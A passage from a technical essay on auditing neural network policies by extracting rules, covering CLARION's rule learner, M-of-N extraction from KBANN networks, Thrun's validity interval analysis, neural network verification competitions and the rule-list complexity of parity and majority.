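General statements can only come from revision, and revision made the rules perform worse. Four pairs of versions differed only in whether they revised their rules. In every pair, the agent using rules alone took more moves with revision, in both mazes. In the 80% version, its average in the first maze rose from 13.48 moves to 106.58. The rule lists also got longer, from 7.28 rules to 9.12 in that version. Sun and colleagues remark only that generalization by itself did not speed up learning.

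An auditor would want revision to turn many specific rules into a few broad ones, but here it produced more rules and a worse policy. The revised lists might still be more faithful to the network, since a faithful description of a poorly performing network would also perform poorly, but we can't tell from move counts.

The rules also changed the network. After 60 episodes, a network trained without rules needed 149 moves in the first maze. The networks from the eight CLARION versions, tested alone, needed between 36 and 118. This advantage mostly disappeared in the larger maze, where four of the eight networks beat plain Q-learning's 1,681 moves and four did worse.

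*Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning* (2026) describes LEGIBLE, a method that mines rules from a trained policy, generalizes them using knowledge of the task, and forces the policy to obey them. If performance improves, the policy had not learned the general rule. By the same reasoning, the gap between 234 and 1,290 moves is evidence of the network's weaknesses. An auditor could report CLARION's rules as candidates for what the network has failed to learn, rather than as what it has learned.

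### The minefield

Sun and colleagues also tested CLARION on a harder task, in which the agent steers a simulated underwater vessel through a minefield to a target. Seven sonar readings show how close the mines are, from 45 degrees left to 45 degrees right. Other gauges show the remaining fuel and the target's direction and distance. At each step, the agent decides how sharply to turn and how fast to go. It fails if it hits a mine or hasn't reached the target after 200 steps.

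With 10 mines in a new random layout each time, Q-learning alone succeeded in an average of 38.1 of its 500 training episodes (about 8%), while the four CLARION versions averaged 254.2 to 301.5 (about 51% to 60%). These totals include the early episodes, so the agents probably succeeded more often once trained.

This is good evidence that rules help an agent learn, but not that they describe the network, because the 1996 paper gives no separate results for the two levels in the minefield. Those results would have been useful, because the policies that need an audit are much more like the minefield policy than the maze policy. If each sonar had only three possible readings, the seven sonars alone would give 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, so a short list of rules would have to generalize. In the minefield, revising the rules raised the number of successes from 278.9 to 301.3 when the rules had a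 weight of 10%, but lowered it from 301.5 to 254.2 when they had a weight of 20%.

### People who had to explain themselves

The minefield task came from the US Naval Research Laboratory, and people can play it too. Gordon and Subramanian's *A Cognitive Model of Learning to Navigate* builds a model from records of people learning the task, using what the players said as well as what they did. Sun and colleagues were more interested in how talking affects the player.

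In their 1998 study, Sun and colleagues trained people under five kinds of condition, mostly with 60 mines:

- **Standard.** People played 100 episodes a day for five days.
- **Verbalization.** They did the same, but also stepped through replays of selected episodes and described what they had been thinking. One group did this on the first, third and fifth days, and another only on the fifth.
- **Over-verbalization.** People had a single session of 25 episodes and had to verbalize on 15 of them.
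- **Dual task.** While steering, people listened to a word about every three seconds and responded when it belonged to a target category.
- **Transfer.** People trained with 30 mines, with or without the second task, until they succeeded 80% of the time in two consecutive blocks. They then moved to 60 mines.

Each experiment compared ten people with ten runs of CLARION. The second task made both the people and the model perform worse, during training and after the move to 60 mines. Some verbalization helped, since over the first four days the one verbalization group that had begun explaining itself did significantly better than the other. The model showed a similar gain.

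The over-verbalization group performed very poorly, succeeding in 10% of episodes, compared with 33% for the regular verbalization group. One person in the over-verbalization group succeeded in 60% of episodes, and without that person the group's rate was about 3%.

The two groups differed in how much they practiced as well as in how much they verbalized, so the comparison doesn't show that forcing a skill into words destroys it. The regular group had 500 episodes over five days, while the over-verbalization group had 25. The 1998 paper doesn't specify which of the regular group's episodes the 33% covers. If it covers all five days, lack of practice could explain much of the difference. A fairer comparison would add a third group that did 25 episodes without talking.

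Better evidence of harm comes from a different kind of task, insight problems. In *Thoughts Beyond Words*, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) interrupted people working on such problems and asked some to describe their strategies, while the others did something unrelated. Those who described their strategies solved significantly fewer problems, and a second experiment found the same result.

Psychologists first explained effects like this as a verbal description interfering with the original memory. *Verbalization produces a transfer inappropriate processing shift* (2002) argues that this can't account for many of the findings, and that talking temporarily makes people less able to use certain nonverbal processes. People would then keep the skill but rely on it less. Adding a rule can have the same effect in CLARION.

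Sun and colleagues gave two different explanations, within about a year, for why moderate verbalization helped in the minefield. In *A Summary of Skill Learning Using A Bottom-Up Model*, Sun, Merrill and Peterson (1997) attributed much of the benefit to rehearsing earlier episodes, and they modeled verbalization by replaying episodes to the agent. In 1998, they attributed the benefit mainly to learning more rules and to a lesser extent to rehearsal, so they also lowered the thresholds for creating rules.

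Both versions fit the data. The 1997 model's learning curve correlated with the human one at 0.84 in the verbalization condition, and the 1998 correlations ranged from 0.82 to 0.91 across three conditions. Learning curves tend to rise and then level off, so high correlations between them are easy to get. We can't infer from them whether people improved because they formed rules or because they saw their mistakes again.

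Sun and colleagues accept part of this problem. They say they cannot verify the contributions of the two levels directly, so they varied the training conditions to do it indirectly. An experimenter can switch off explicit knowledge in the model to measure its effect on performance, as the maze study showed, but cannot do this with a person. The 1998 paper compares people only with agents that use both levels.

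For auditing, I think the human results are mostly a warning about when to ask for an explanation. A person who explains a skill while learning it may end up with a different skill, and so may CLARION. Sun and colleagues reproduced the over-verbalization result by lowering the rule-learning thresholds further, so in their model, pushing an agent harder to form rules can make it perform worse. An auditor who queries a frozen copy of a finished network avoids this problem.

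### From single actions to whole plans

A rule gives one action for one kind of situation, but an auditor may also want to know where a series of actions is meant to lead. In later work, Sun tried to extract whole plans from reinforcement learners. *Knowledge extraction from reinforcement learning* presents rule extraction and plan extraction as two versions of the same project. Its abstract lists better learning and more usable results as advantages, but does not list fidelity.

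In Sun and Sessions's *Learning Plans without a priori Knowledge* (2000), an agent first learns a reactive policy by reinforcement learning or dynamic programming, starting with no task-specific knowledge. A separate program then searches for an explicit plan, using the learned values to select promising sequences of actions.

The program uses *beam search*, which extends several partial plans at once and keeps only the best few at each step. With three actions, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible ten-step plans. A beam search that keeps two partial plans considers three options at the first step and six at each of the other nine, or 57 in total. Because actions can have random results, the program also has to work out how likely each partial plan is to lead to each state.

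Sun describes the extracted plans as *open-loop* policies, meaning that the agent carries out the sequence without checking the result of each move. This makes a plan easy to read, but it can badly misrepresent the policy it came from. Suppose a robot needs four moves to reach its goal, and each move has a 10% chance of failing and leaving the robot where it was. A fixed plan of four moves works only if all of them succeed, which has a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The original policy chooses each move based on the robot's current position, so the robot retries any move that fails. It will almost certainly arrive, after about 4.4 moves on average. An auditor who judged the policy by its extracted plan would therefore underestimate it, whereas one who judged CLARION's network by its maze rules would usually overestimate it.

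It's also unclear whether the network itself represents this plan, because the search program builds it from the learned values and the likely results of actions. Some networks do seem to represent plans. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They found that it forms plans internally using concepts it had learned, although nobody had built a planning procedure into its training. They had to examine the network's internal representations to find this out. A search like Sun's wouldn't show whether a network plans, because it could produce a sensible plan either way.

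Searching for a plan also requires knowing what each action leads to, and Q-values combine that with the reward. *Extracting World Models From Q-values* calls this a safety threat because it prevents people from separating what an agent expects to happen from what it is trying to achieve. The poster proves conditions under which one can recover the environment's dynamics from Q-values, given one or more known reward functions.

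Yau, Russell and Hadfield prove, though, that no general method can recover an agent's intended outcome after training in traditional reinforcement learning, because some of the information is gone by then. For example, if a building has two exits, each three moves away and worth a reward of 1, then with a discount factor of 0.9, heading for either exit has a value of 0.9² = 0.81. You can't tell from that value which exit the agent expects to reach.

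Yau and colleagues collect the missing information while the agent trains. This is an argument for building the explanation during learning, as CLARION does, rather than relying only on the frozen copy. But they also prove that their explanations are consistent with the Q-values the agent has learned, and RER has no such guarantee.

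## Rules read from the weights of classifier networks

In the 1990s, several researchers derived rules from the weights of trained networks. CLARION's rule learner never examines the weights. The researchers' networks were mostly *classifiers*, which sort inputs into categories. Their methods are also relevant to policies, because a policy that always takes its top-ranked action sorts observations into categories, one for each action.

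### Counting conditions

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, made the problem easier by building the initial network from handwritten rules. Their program, KBANN, gives each term in the rules its own unit, with strong links to the term's conditions and weak links to other units to leave room for learning. Ordinary training then corrects the rules by adjusting the weights. Because the hidden units start out with names, the extracted rules can refer to them by name, which CLARION's rules can't do.

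The standard way to extract rules from such a network was to take each unit and look for every set of incoming links strong enough to switch it on, whatever its other inputs. Each set becomes a rule. Towell and Shavlik call this method SUBSET. The number of possible sets doubles with each added link, and a unit with 20 incoming links has over a million, so any practical version has to stop the search early.

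They noticed that SUBSET's long lists often repeated a simpler pattern, the *M-of-N rule*, which holds when at least M of N listed conditions are true. The rule is an "and" when M equals N, an "or" when M is 1, and a majority vote when M is just over half of N. One M-of-N rule can replace many rules that use only "and". For example, "at least 5 of these 10" would take 252 of them.

Their method finds these rules in six steps. An earlier paper, Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrates the steps with a unit Z that has seven inputs, A to G, and switches on when their weighted sum exceeds 10.9.

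1. **Cluster the weights.** The program merges links with similar weights until no two groups are within 0.25 of each other. For Z, this puts A, C and F in a group near 6.1, and the other four inputs in a group near 1.1.
2. **Average each group.** Every link in a group now gets the same weight, 6.1 or 1.1.
3. **Remove groups that don't matter.** The four light links can add at most 4.4. With one heavy link they reach 10.5, which is too little, while two heavy links reach 12.2 on their own. The light links never decide the outcome, so the program drops them. Where arithmetic doesn't settle the question, the program silences each group on every training example and drops the groups that never make a difference.
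4. **Retrain the thresholds** with the weights frozen, because the earlier steps may have raised the error rate.
5. **Write out the unit.** Z is on if 6.1 times the number of true inputs among A, C and F exceeds 10.9.
6. **Simplify.** Z is on if at least 2 of A, C and F are true.

The method assumes that every unit is either fully on or fully off, and that training has not changed what the units mean.

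Steps 3 and 4 are a concern for an audit. A group of links that matters only for some unusual input will disappear if no training example contains that input. Retraining the thresholds to reduce the error rate also pulls the rules towards the right answers, which may differ from the network's own answers.

### Tests on DNA

Towell and Shavlik tried the method on two problems from molecular biology. In the first, the network had to recognize promoters, short stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. They had 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long, and began with 14 rules from the biological literature that rejected every sequence. The resulting network had about 3,000 links. In the second, the network had to find splice junctions, the boundaries between DNA that the cell keeps and DNA that it cuts out when making a protein. For this they used 1,000 examples.

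On sequences outside the training set, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the networks, with no statistically significant difference on either problem. SUBSET's rules were significantly worse. On promoters, the M-of-N rules were also more accurate than the rules from three programs that learn without a network.

The M-of-N rule sets were also small. SUBSET produced an average of 322 rules for promoters and 364 for splice junctions, while the M-of-N method extracted nine from a promoter network trained on all the examples. Not all nine are easy to read. One adds 3.8 for each letter that matches a certain pattern, adds 3.0 for each match with a second pattern, subtracts 3.0 for each match with a third, and holds if the total exceeds 10. Towell and Shavlik admit that the rules are "somewhat murky", but nine are few enough for an expert to work through.

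They also measured fidelity, and they split the results by whether the network's answer was correct. All the figures are for training examples.

| | Promoters: SUBSET | Promoters: M-of-N | Splice junctions: SUBSET | Splice junctions: M-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the network overall | 87% | 99% | 86% | 93% |
| When the network is right | 90% | 98% | 87% | 95% |
| When the network is wrong | 24% | 10% | 38% | 31% |

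(The promoter figures for M-of-N don't quite fit together, since an overall rate can't be higher than both of its parts. Rounding may explain it.)

The rules had 99% fidelity to the promoter network but reproduced only a tenth of its mistakes. The figures for the splice-junction network imply that it was wrong on about 31 of every 1,000 training examples, and that the rules would reproduce about 10 of those mistakes.

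Extracted rules also usually did better than the network in tests on the MONK's problems, a set of artificial puzzles with 432 possible inputs and known answers. One is to decide whether exactly two of six conditions hold, which takes 15 ordinary rules or a single rule with two M-of-N clauses. Towell and Shavlik gave the network slightly wrong starting rules and counted how many examples it needed before it classified all 432 inputs correctly. In all but one of the cases they plot, the extracted rules needed fewer examples than the network. The network had fitted its training examples perfectly but still misclassified other inputs because many weak links added up to a wrong answer. Extracting the rules removed those links, which corrected the mistakes.

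Towell and Shavlik count this as a success, and it was one for their purpose of finding better rules about DNA. An auditor who wanted to know about the weak links would instead have received a correct description of the DNA problem.

Reading the weights showed that training had made part of the promoter network irrelevant. Four of the network's 14 starting rules concerned *conformation*, the way the DNA helix twists, but the extracted rules don't mention it. The cause probably lies in the data, because one of the programs without a network dropped the same rules and another seldom used them.

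The method's main limitation is that it assumes the network began as rules, an assumption that random starting weights violate. Even the rules extracted from a KBANN network can be misleading. If the starting rules lack a concept that the task requires, training may repurpose an existing unit to represent it. The unit keeps its old name, so the extracted rule uses that name for a different concept.

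### Putting the rules back

Another option is to make the network more like rules while it learns. Clayton McMillan, Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky did this in the Connectionist Scientist Game, a system that repeatedly extracts rules during training and returns them to the network. It works much like the M-of-N method but assumes only two groups of links, one with a large positive weight and one with a weight of zero. Towell and Shavlik thought this assumption useful for simple puzzles but probably too restrictive for real data.

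*Rule Induction through Integrated Symbolic and Subsymbolic Processing* (McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky, 1991) describes a related network, RuleNet, which learns condition-action rules for manipulating strings of symbols. Several times during training, the system extracts rules, injects them into the network and continues training. RuleNet learned and generalized better than the other neural networks tested.

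CLARION stores its rules separately from the network, so the two can come to disagree. Injecting the rules into the network brings it closer to them again. An auditor might get a more faithful list this way, but only by changing the network to match the list, and only until further training changes it again. Injecting rules doesn't help with auditing a network that somebody else has already trained.

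### Proving that a rule holds

In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Sebastian Thrun, then at the University of Bonn, wanted a method that would work on ordinary trained networks, including those with distributed representations. His method, *validity interval analysis*, therefore takes a proposed rule about the network's inputs and outputs and tries to prove it, instead of translating units into rules.

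A small example shows how. Suppose a single unit decides whether the warehouse robot drives forward. Its inputs are $x_1$, how clear the way ahead is, and $x_2$, how clear the right side is, both from 0 to 1. The robot drives forward when this sum is above zero:

$$s = 6x_1 - 4x_2 - 1$$

The proposed rule is "if $x_1$ is at least 0.8 and $x_2$ is at most 0.5, drive forward". The test starts by assuming that the rule fails, meaning that some input in this range gives $s \le 0$. The forward phase then calculates the smallest possible sum, $6(0.8) - 4(0.5) - 1 = 1.8$, and the largest, $6 - 0 - 1 = 5$. Every possible sum is therefore above zero, so the assumption is false and the rule holds for every input in the range.

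A wider rule has $x_1$ at least 0.5 and $x_2$ at most 0.6. The sum $s$ can now be anywhere from −0.4 to 5, so the forward phase can't exclude a failure. The backward phase narrows down the inputs that could cause one. For $s$ to be zero or less, $6x_1$ can be at most $1 + 4(0.6) = 3.4$, so $x_1$ is at most about 0.567. Likewise, $4x_2$ must be at least $6(0.5) - 1 = 2$, so $x_2$ is at least 0.5. Any failure must lie within these limits, and some inputs there do fail, such as $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.6$. Raising the lower limit on $x_1$ to 0.57 excludes them. The smallest sum is then 0.02, which proves the narrower rule.

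In a larger network, Thrun's program gives every unit an interval of possible values and shrinks the intervals layer by layer in both directions. It does this with linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value that a set of linear constraints allows. If an interval becomes empty, no input can violate the rule. If the intervals stop shrinking before that, the program hasn't shown whether the rule is true.

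True rules can fail this test because intervals lose information between layers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) give an example in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between −1 and 1, and let one layer compute $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$. Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, a forward pass that uses only these intervals gives a range of −4 to 4. But $y_1 + y_2 = 2x_1$, which lies between −2 and 2. The intervals allow $y_1$ and $y_2$ to both equal 2, which no input can produce. Thrun's backward phase can recover some of the lost information, but he reports that handling the layers separately still makes the intervals too wide and can prevent the program from confirming correct rules.

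### Ten thousand rules for a robot arm

Thrun tested the method on a network with five hidden units that he had trained on 8,192 examples to predict the position of a robot arm's tip from the arm's joint angles. The arm stood on a table, and some joint positions would drive the tip into it. He wanted rules that separated these unsafe positions from safe ones.

The program picked a random joint position that no rule covered yet, started with a rule for that position alone, and widened it as long as it could prove the result. Some rules became very general. Under one, the arm is safe whenever its second joint is at most 90.5 degrees and its third is at most 27.3 degrees, regardless of the other joints. This rule covers 17.1% of all joint positions.

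Most of the later rules were much narrower.

| Rules extracted | Share of joint positions covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

(Thrun also writes that 11 rules are enough to cover more than half of the positions, which is hard to square with these figures.)

The last 9,000 rules added less than 23 percentage points of coverage. Each rule describes a box, with an upper and a lower limit for each joint, but the boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved. Boxes fit badly against a curve, so the program needs more and smaller ones as it gets closer to the boundary. Thrun notes that no finite number would cover everything. The gaps lie close to the boundary, where an auditor most needs coverage because a small error in the network could send the arm into the table.

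The proofs apply to the network, not to the arm. If the network wrongly predicts that a position is safe, the method can prove a rule that classifies that position as safe. The rules therefore preserve the network's mistakes, as an audit requires, whereas the M-of-N method removed most of them.

Although the tasks differ, the two studies show that an auditor has to trade readability against guaranteed accuracy. Towell and Shavlik's nine rules fit on a page and usually match the network's output, but they carry no guarantee for any particular input. Each of Thrun's rules is correct for every input in its range, but 10,000 rules are too many to read and still leave 15.6% of the positions uncovered. Thrun doubted that anyone would find a general way to avoid this trade-off. "Neural networks are their own best description", he wrote, and compact rules may not suit a complex network.

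An auditor who needs only a few guarantees can avoid much of this trade-off. Thrun points out that the proposed rules can come from anywhere, including another learning program, so they could come from CLARION. A CLARION rule recommending a left turn is true of the network if the Q-value for turning left is higher than the other Q-values for every input the rule covers. The minefield has too many possible sensor readings to check one by one, but an interval proof could show which rules are true of the network and which describe only the task.

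### From rule extraction to verification

Work on reading rules from weights continued for some years. *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks* (d'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay, 2001) reported very high fidelity on textbook examples and real applications. Many later researchers instead trained a readable model to imitate the network's outputs, which works regardless of the network's internal structure.

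Thrun's way of proving rules is still used in a field called neural network verification. Researchers write down a property, such as "if the inputs are in these ranges, the output is in that range", and a program tries to prove it or find a counterexample. The programs don't produce a list of rules. The general name for passing limits through a network's layers is *bound propagation*, which *Verified SHAP* (2026) calls a key ingredient of the best current tools.

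These tools have partly solved the problem of loose intervals. A method called CROWN tracks how each layer depends on the original inputs, so in the example above it finds the exact range of −2 to 2. If the intervals are still too loose, a tool can split the problem into smaller cases and try again. Given enough time, this always produces an answer, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. For networks of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative sum, the problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case.

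Researchers in neural network verification hold a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven. The 2026 problems show what size of network researchers now try to verify, though the tools did not necessarily solve every problem.

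| Network | Parameters | What each property covers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | every state within fixed limits |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | ranges of five flight measurements |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | tiny changes to all pixels of one image |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | changes to between one and all 150,528 pixels of one image |

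VGG-16 is much larger than Thrun's network, but the properties checked on it concern inputs close to single images. A rule about a policy is more like the safety certificates, which have to hold across the whole range of states, and the networks with those certificates have only a few thousand parameters.

Proofs can take a lot of computing time even when they cover only images close to a given one. Ladner and colleagues include results for six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, the competition's winning tool ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 properties, or about 5%, and on 14% for one of the networks. The difficulty also depends on which changes to the image are allowed. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe tight, scalable proofs as an open challenge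 when the limit applies to the overall size of the change rather than to each pixel separately.

Memory is another limit. In a test of memory use, Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the work between two graphics processors and computed bounds for a network with over a billion weights but only one hidden layer. They also proved a property of a much smaller image classifier, whose weights take up about 95 megabytes.

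A proof can also be wrong because of errors in the program that produces it. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one, and some of its problems contain hidden counterexamples to catch tools that report false proofs. Such checks seem wise, since the second-place tool was written in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. Rounding is another source of error, because many tools use exact numbers in their proofs while the network runs on rounded ones, so a proof may not hold for the network as it runs.

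One competition problem comes close to what an auditor of policies would want. Its network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images, and researchers had already approximated it with simple linear formulas, each for its own region. The tools must prove that the network's output stays within a stated margin of the readable formula throughout the region. To make this feasible, the researchers attached a second network that generates the camera image from four numbers, including the aircraft's position and heading. The combined network has about 203,000 parameters. A proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, which may not include everything a real camera would see.

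## Parity and majority, two functions that short if-then lists cannot express

Thrun's 10,000 rules for the robot arm left gaps because boxes fit a curved boundary badly. A cleverer search might have done better. For two much simpler functions, majority and parity, mathematicians have worked out the exact minimum number of rules a list needs, so no search could find a shorter one.

Both functions take n inputs, each on or off, and return yes or no. Each rule requires certain inputs to be on or off. The answer is "yes" if the inputs match at least one rule and "no" otherwise. Logicians call such a list a formula in disjunctive normal form. Each rule must be correct on its own. In an ordered list, like the earlier one for the maze, a rule can depend on the rules above it, so the exact counts below don't apply.

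### Majority

Majority returns yes when more than half of the inputs are on. A network can compute it with a single unit. For nine inputs, each input has a weight of 1, and the unit switches on when the sum exceeds 4.5.

The nine-input majority function takes 126 plain rules. Each rule must require at least five inputs to be on. If it required only four, it would also fit the case where those four are on and the other five are off, where the answer is no. There are 126 ways to have exactly five inputs on, and a rule that fits one of them must require exactly those five inputs, so it can't fit any of the others. Each case therefore needs its own rule, and together the 126 rules cover every majority. For 21 inputs the number is 352,716. *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits* (Blais and Tan, 2013) credits the general formula to Quine.

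If rules may also say "at least M of these N", as Towell and Shavlik's do, "at least 5 of 9" is enough.

Shorter lists of plain rules can still approximate the majority of all nine inputs, for example by taking the majority of only some of them. The table shows how often such lists agree with the full majority, counting all 512 possible input combinations equally.

| Inputs used | Rules | Conditions per rule | Agreement |
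|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 64% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 71% |
| 5 | 10 | 3 | 79% |
| 7 | 35 | 4 | 86% |
| 9 | 126 | 5 | 100% |

The 35-rule list makes mistakes only when four or five inputs are on and the vote is closest, so its errors fall near the decision boundary, as they did with the robot arm. Other lists of the same length may do better.

Approximation helps more as the number of inputs, $n$, grows, but not enough to keep the list readable. Amano (2009), in *Bounds on the Size of Small Depth Circuits for Approximating Majority*, proves that for any fixed error rate, the number of rules in the approximate list grows exponentially with the square root of $n$. The exact list grows almost as fast as $2^n$.

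### Parity

Parity returns yes when an odd number of inputs are on. An exact list of if-then rules for parity needs $2^{n-1}$ rules, each with a condition on all n inputs. For ten inputs, that is 512 rules with ten conditions each. Blais and Tan credit this result to Lupanov. No function of n inputs needs a longer list.

For parity over ten inputs, a rule that names only nine fits two cases that differ in the remaining input. One is odd and the other even, so the rule is right half the time. Leaving out more inputs gives the same split, so a rule that names nine inputs is no more accurate than one that names none. Short rules work much better for majority. With nine inputs, a rule that requires only four to be on is right in 31 of the 32 cases it fits, or about 97%.

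A list of partial rules can be slightly more accurate than its individual rules. Suppose the ten inputs are split into two groups of five. Each group has 16 patterns with an odd number of inputs on, and the list has one "yes" rule for each, making 32 rules with five conditions each. The list is wrong only when both groups are odd, so it agrees with parity on 75% of inputs, although each rule is right only half the time. The improvement comes from the cases that no rule fits, where both groups are even and "no" is always correct.

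*Approximating Boolean Functions with Disjunctive Normal Form* (2020) gives the general size for 75% agreement as $2^{n/2}$ rules with n/2 conditions each. Higher agreement takes more rules. For 95% agreement on 20 inputs, Blais and Tan's construction uses 262,144 rules, half as many as the exact list. Their lower bound shows that any list with that level of agreement needs at least about 38,000.

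They also prove that almost every function is harder to approximate than parity. This comes from counting all possible functions, most of which have no pattern. People train networks on tasks that have patterns, so an auditor can't use the result to estimate how often a trained policy will be hard to summarize briefly.

### CLARION's rule learner on parity

A task with one step per episode can show how RER would handle parity. A CLARION agent sees ten inputs, answers "odd" or "even", and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. RER uses this reward to evaluate each step.

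When the agent correctly answers "odd", RER creates a rule that names all ten inputs. Each input has only two values, so accepting a second value means ignoring that input. The rule therefore has ten wider variations. Suppose the agent has tried "odd" eight times in every state:

| Condition for answering "odd" | Positive | Negative | Adjusted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rule: all ten inputs | 8 | 0 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
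| Any widened rule: nine inputs | 8 | 8 | 9/18 = 0.50 |
| Match-all: any state | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.50 |

The rule has a gain of 0.85 over match-all, so RER counts it as successful and tries to widen it. But every wider variation has a gain of −0.85 over the current rule, and Sun and colleagues require a gain above zero. Any widening lowers the true success rate from 1 to 0.5. Lucky sampling can't change the outcome, because a wider condition adds only states where "odd" is wrong, so the only matches it can add are negative.

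No rule ever generalizes, and RER also writes separate rules for "even", so with enough practice it ends with 1,024 rules, one for each possible input.

Suppose the ten inputs are replaced with one dimension, the number of inputs that are on. RER might start with "if the number is 3, answer odd". With eight successes at each odd number, widening the rule to "3 or 5" gives 16 positive matches and no negative ones, for an adjusted rate of 17/18, or 0.94. This beats the original rule's 0.90, so the rule widens, and it can keep widening until it accepts 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. A second rule covers the even numbers. The task and the algorithm are unchanged, but the list has shrunk from 1,024 rules to two because a person supplied the count as a dimension, which RER can't invent itself.

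### What makes a list long

The length of a list therefore depends on the rule vocabulary. *On Circuit Complexity of Parity and Majority Functions in Antichain Basis* (2014) gives another example, with building blocks that include statements like "exactly k inputs are on". With these blocks, majority of nine inputs and parity of ten inputs take five blocks each.

This makes a compact summary easy to get unless something limits the vocabulary. If the vocabulary includes the term "whatever the network outputs", every policy has a one-rule summary. A term helps an auditor only if the auditor can work out whether it applies without running the network, as they can with "an odd number of sensors are on".

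A distributed network can compute a function that takes only one rule, so distributed representations alone don't explain long lists. The small network from the discussion of intervals, with $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$, is an example. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the front is open and $x_2$ be 1 if the right is open, with 0 for a wall. Neither hidden unit has a clear meaning, since $y_1 = 1$ can come from an opening in front or on the right, and $y_2 = 0$ from two openings or none. But the next layer adds them and gets $2x_1$. If the robot moves forward whenever this sum exceeds 1, the complete rule is "if the front is open, move forward". One could mix a hundred inputs across a hundred units in the same way. The majority unit has no hidden units, yet it needs 126 plain rules.

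Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, proves a more general version of this point. Suppose a network computes the same function as a small *decision tree*, a flowchart that asks about one input at a time. Suppose also that for each path from the top of the tree, some weighted sum of the network's activations, possibly across every unit, equals 1 when the input follows that path and 0 otherwise. If all inputs are equally likely, an algorithm can then recover an explicit tree in time polynomial in the size of the problem. For other input distributions, the time also grows exponentially with the tree's depth. Without access to the activations, the problem is NP-hard.

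Boix-Adserà also extracted trees from deep networks trained to learn decision trees. This shows that the method can work on trained networks, but in those tests a small tree existed to be found. If a network relies on many overlapping heuristics, as language models seem to when they add numbers, there may be no small tree to extract.

The number of rules needed also depends on which inputs are used to measure fidelity. Suppose a network computes the parity of ten sensors, and in ordinary use at most one sensor is on at a time. Ten rules of the form "if sensor 3 is on, answer yes" then have perfect fidelity on ordinary inputs, whereas the full function needs 512. An auditor reading the ten rules would expect "yes" when two sensors are on, but the network would answer "no".

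Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, found a milder version of this in a classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier sees each image as 16 blocks with four possible values each. Eleven blocks are enough to determine every answer on 510 held-out images, but 15 are needed to do so on all $4^{16}$ (about 4.3 billion) possible images. Simas gives a pair of images for each of the four extra blocks to show why it is needed. The full check was practical because the classifier is a decision tree. For a function given as a general circuit, checking whether even one input is unnecessary is coNP-complete, about as hard as verifying a ReLU network.

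### Do rules only approximate networks?

Paul Smolensky, who later worked on RuleNet, gave the best-known argument that rules can't fully capture what a network does. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), he distinguishes a conceptual level, which uses the concepts people consciously apply to a task, from a subconceptual level of individual units and their activity. CLARION's two levels follow much the same distinction. He hypothesizes that human intuition works like a network that "does not admit a complete, formal, and precise conceptual-level description".

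Any description in ordinary concepts would then have to be informal, imprecise, or incomplete. For example, the 35-rule list for majority is formal but imprecise, "the robot prefers open space" is informal, and a rule that covers only dead ends is incomplete.

A finite set of inputs always has an exact rule list, like the 27-rule list for the maze, written in terms as ordinary as "the front is open". Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, prove the underlying fact for inputs of a fixed size, where the whole input always determines the answer.

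They also show that this fails for text if an explanation can only pick out a passage. The review "great" is positive, but "not great" contains the same word and is negative, so quoting the whole first review doesn't guarantee a positive label. Nine of the ten datasets they tested, which covered molecules, proteins, peptides and sentiment, contained conflicts of this kind. An auditor of a policy that reads text would need rules about what the text leaves out as well as what it contains.

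The reply doesn't really defeat Smolensky, whose detailed hypothesis is that exact conceptual descriptions are not "generally tractable". The 19,683-rule list for nine sensors exists, but nobody can use it. He also meant the processing inside the network, which a table of inputs and actions leaves out. A related objection is that an ordinary symbolic program can simulate any network exactly. Smolensky answers that the program's symbols would stand for activations and connection strengths, not for the concepts of the task.

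Smolensky's hypothesis is harder to defend if distributed coding is supposed to be the reason for it, because the two-unit network has a distributed code and also a complete, formal and precise rule. Smolensky says he is formulating the hypothesis rather than arguing for it, and the word "generally" allows exceptions. Whether a trained policy is an exception depends on the function it has learned, so the auditor has to check each case.

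### How hard it is to find a short explanation

Even when a short explanation exists, finding it may take too long. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares different kinds of model by how hard it is to answer questions about a single decision. In the table, "fast" means in polynomial time.

| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Single unit | Network with hidden layers |
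|---|---|---|---|
| Do these inputs settle the decision? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
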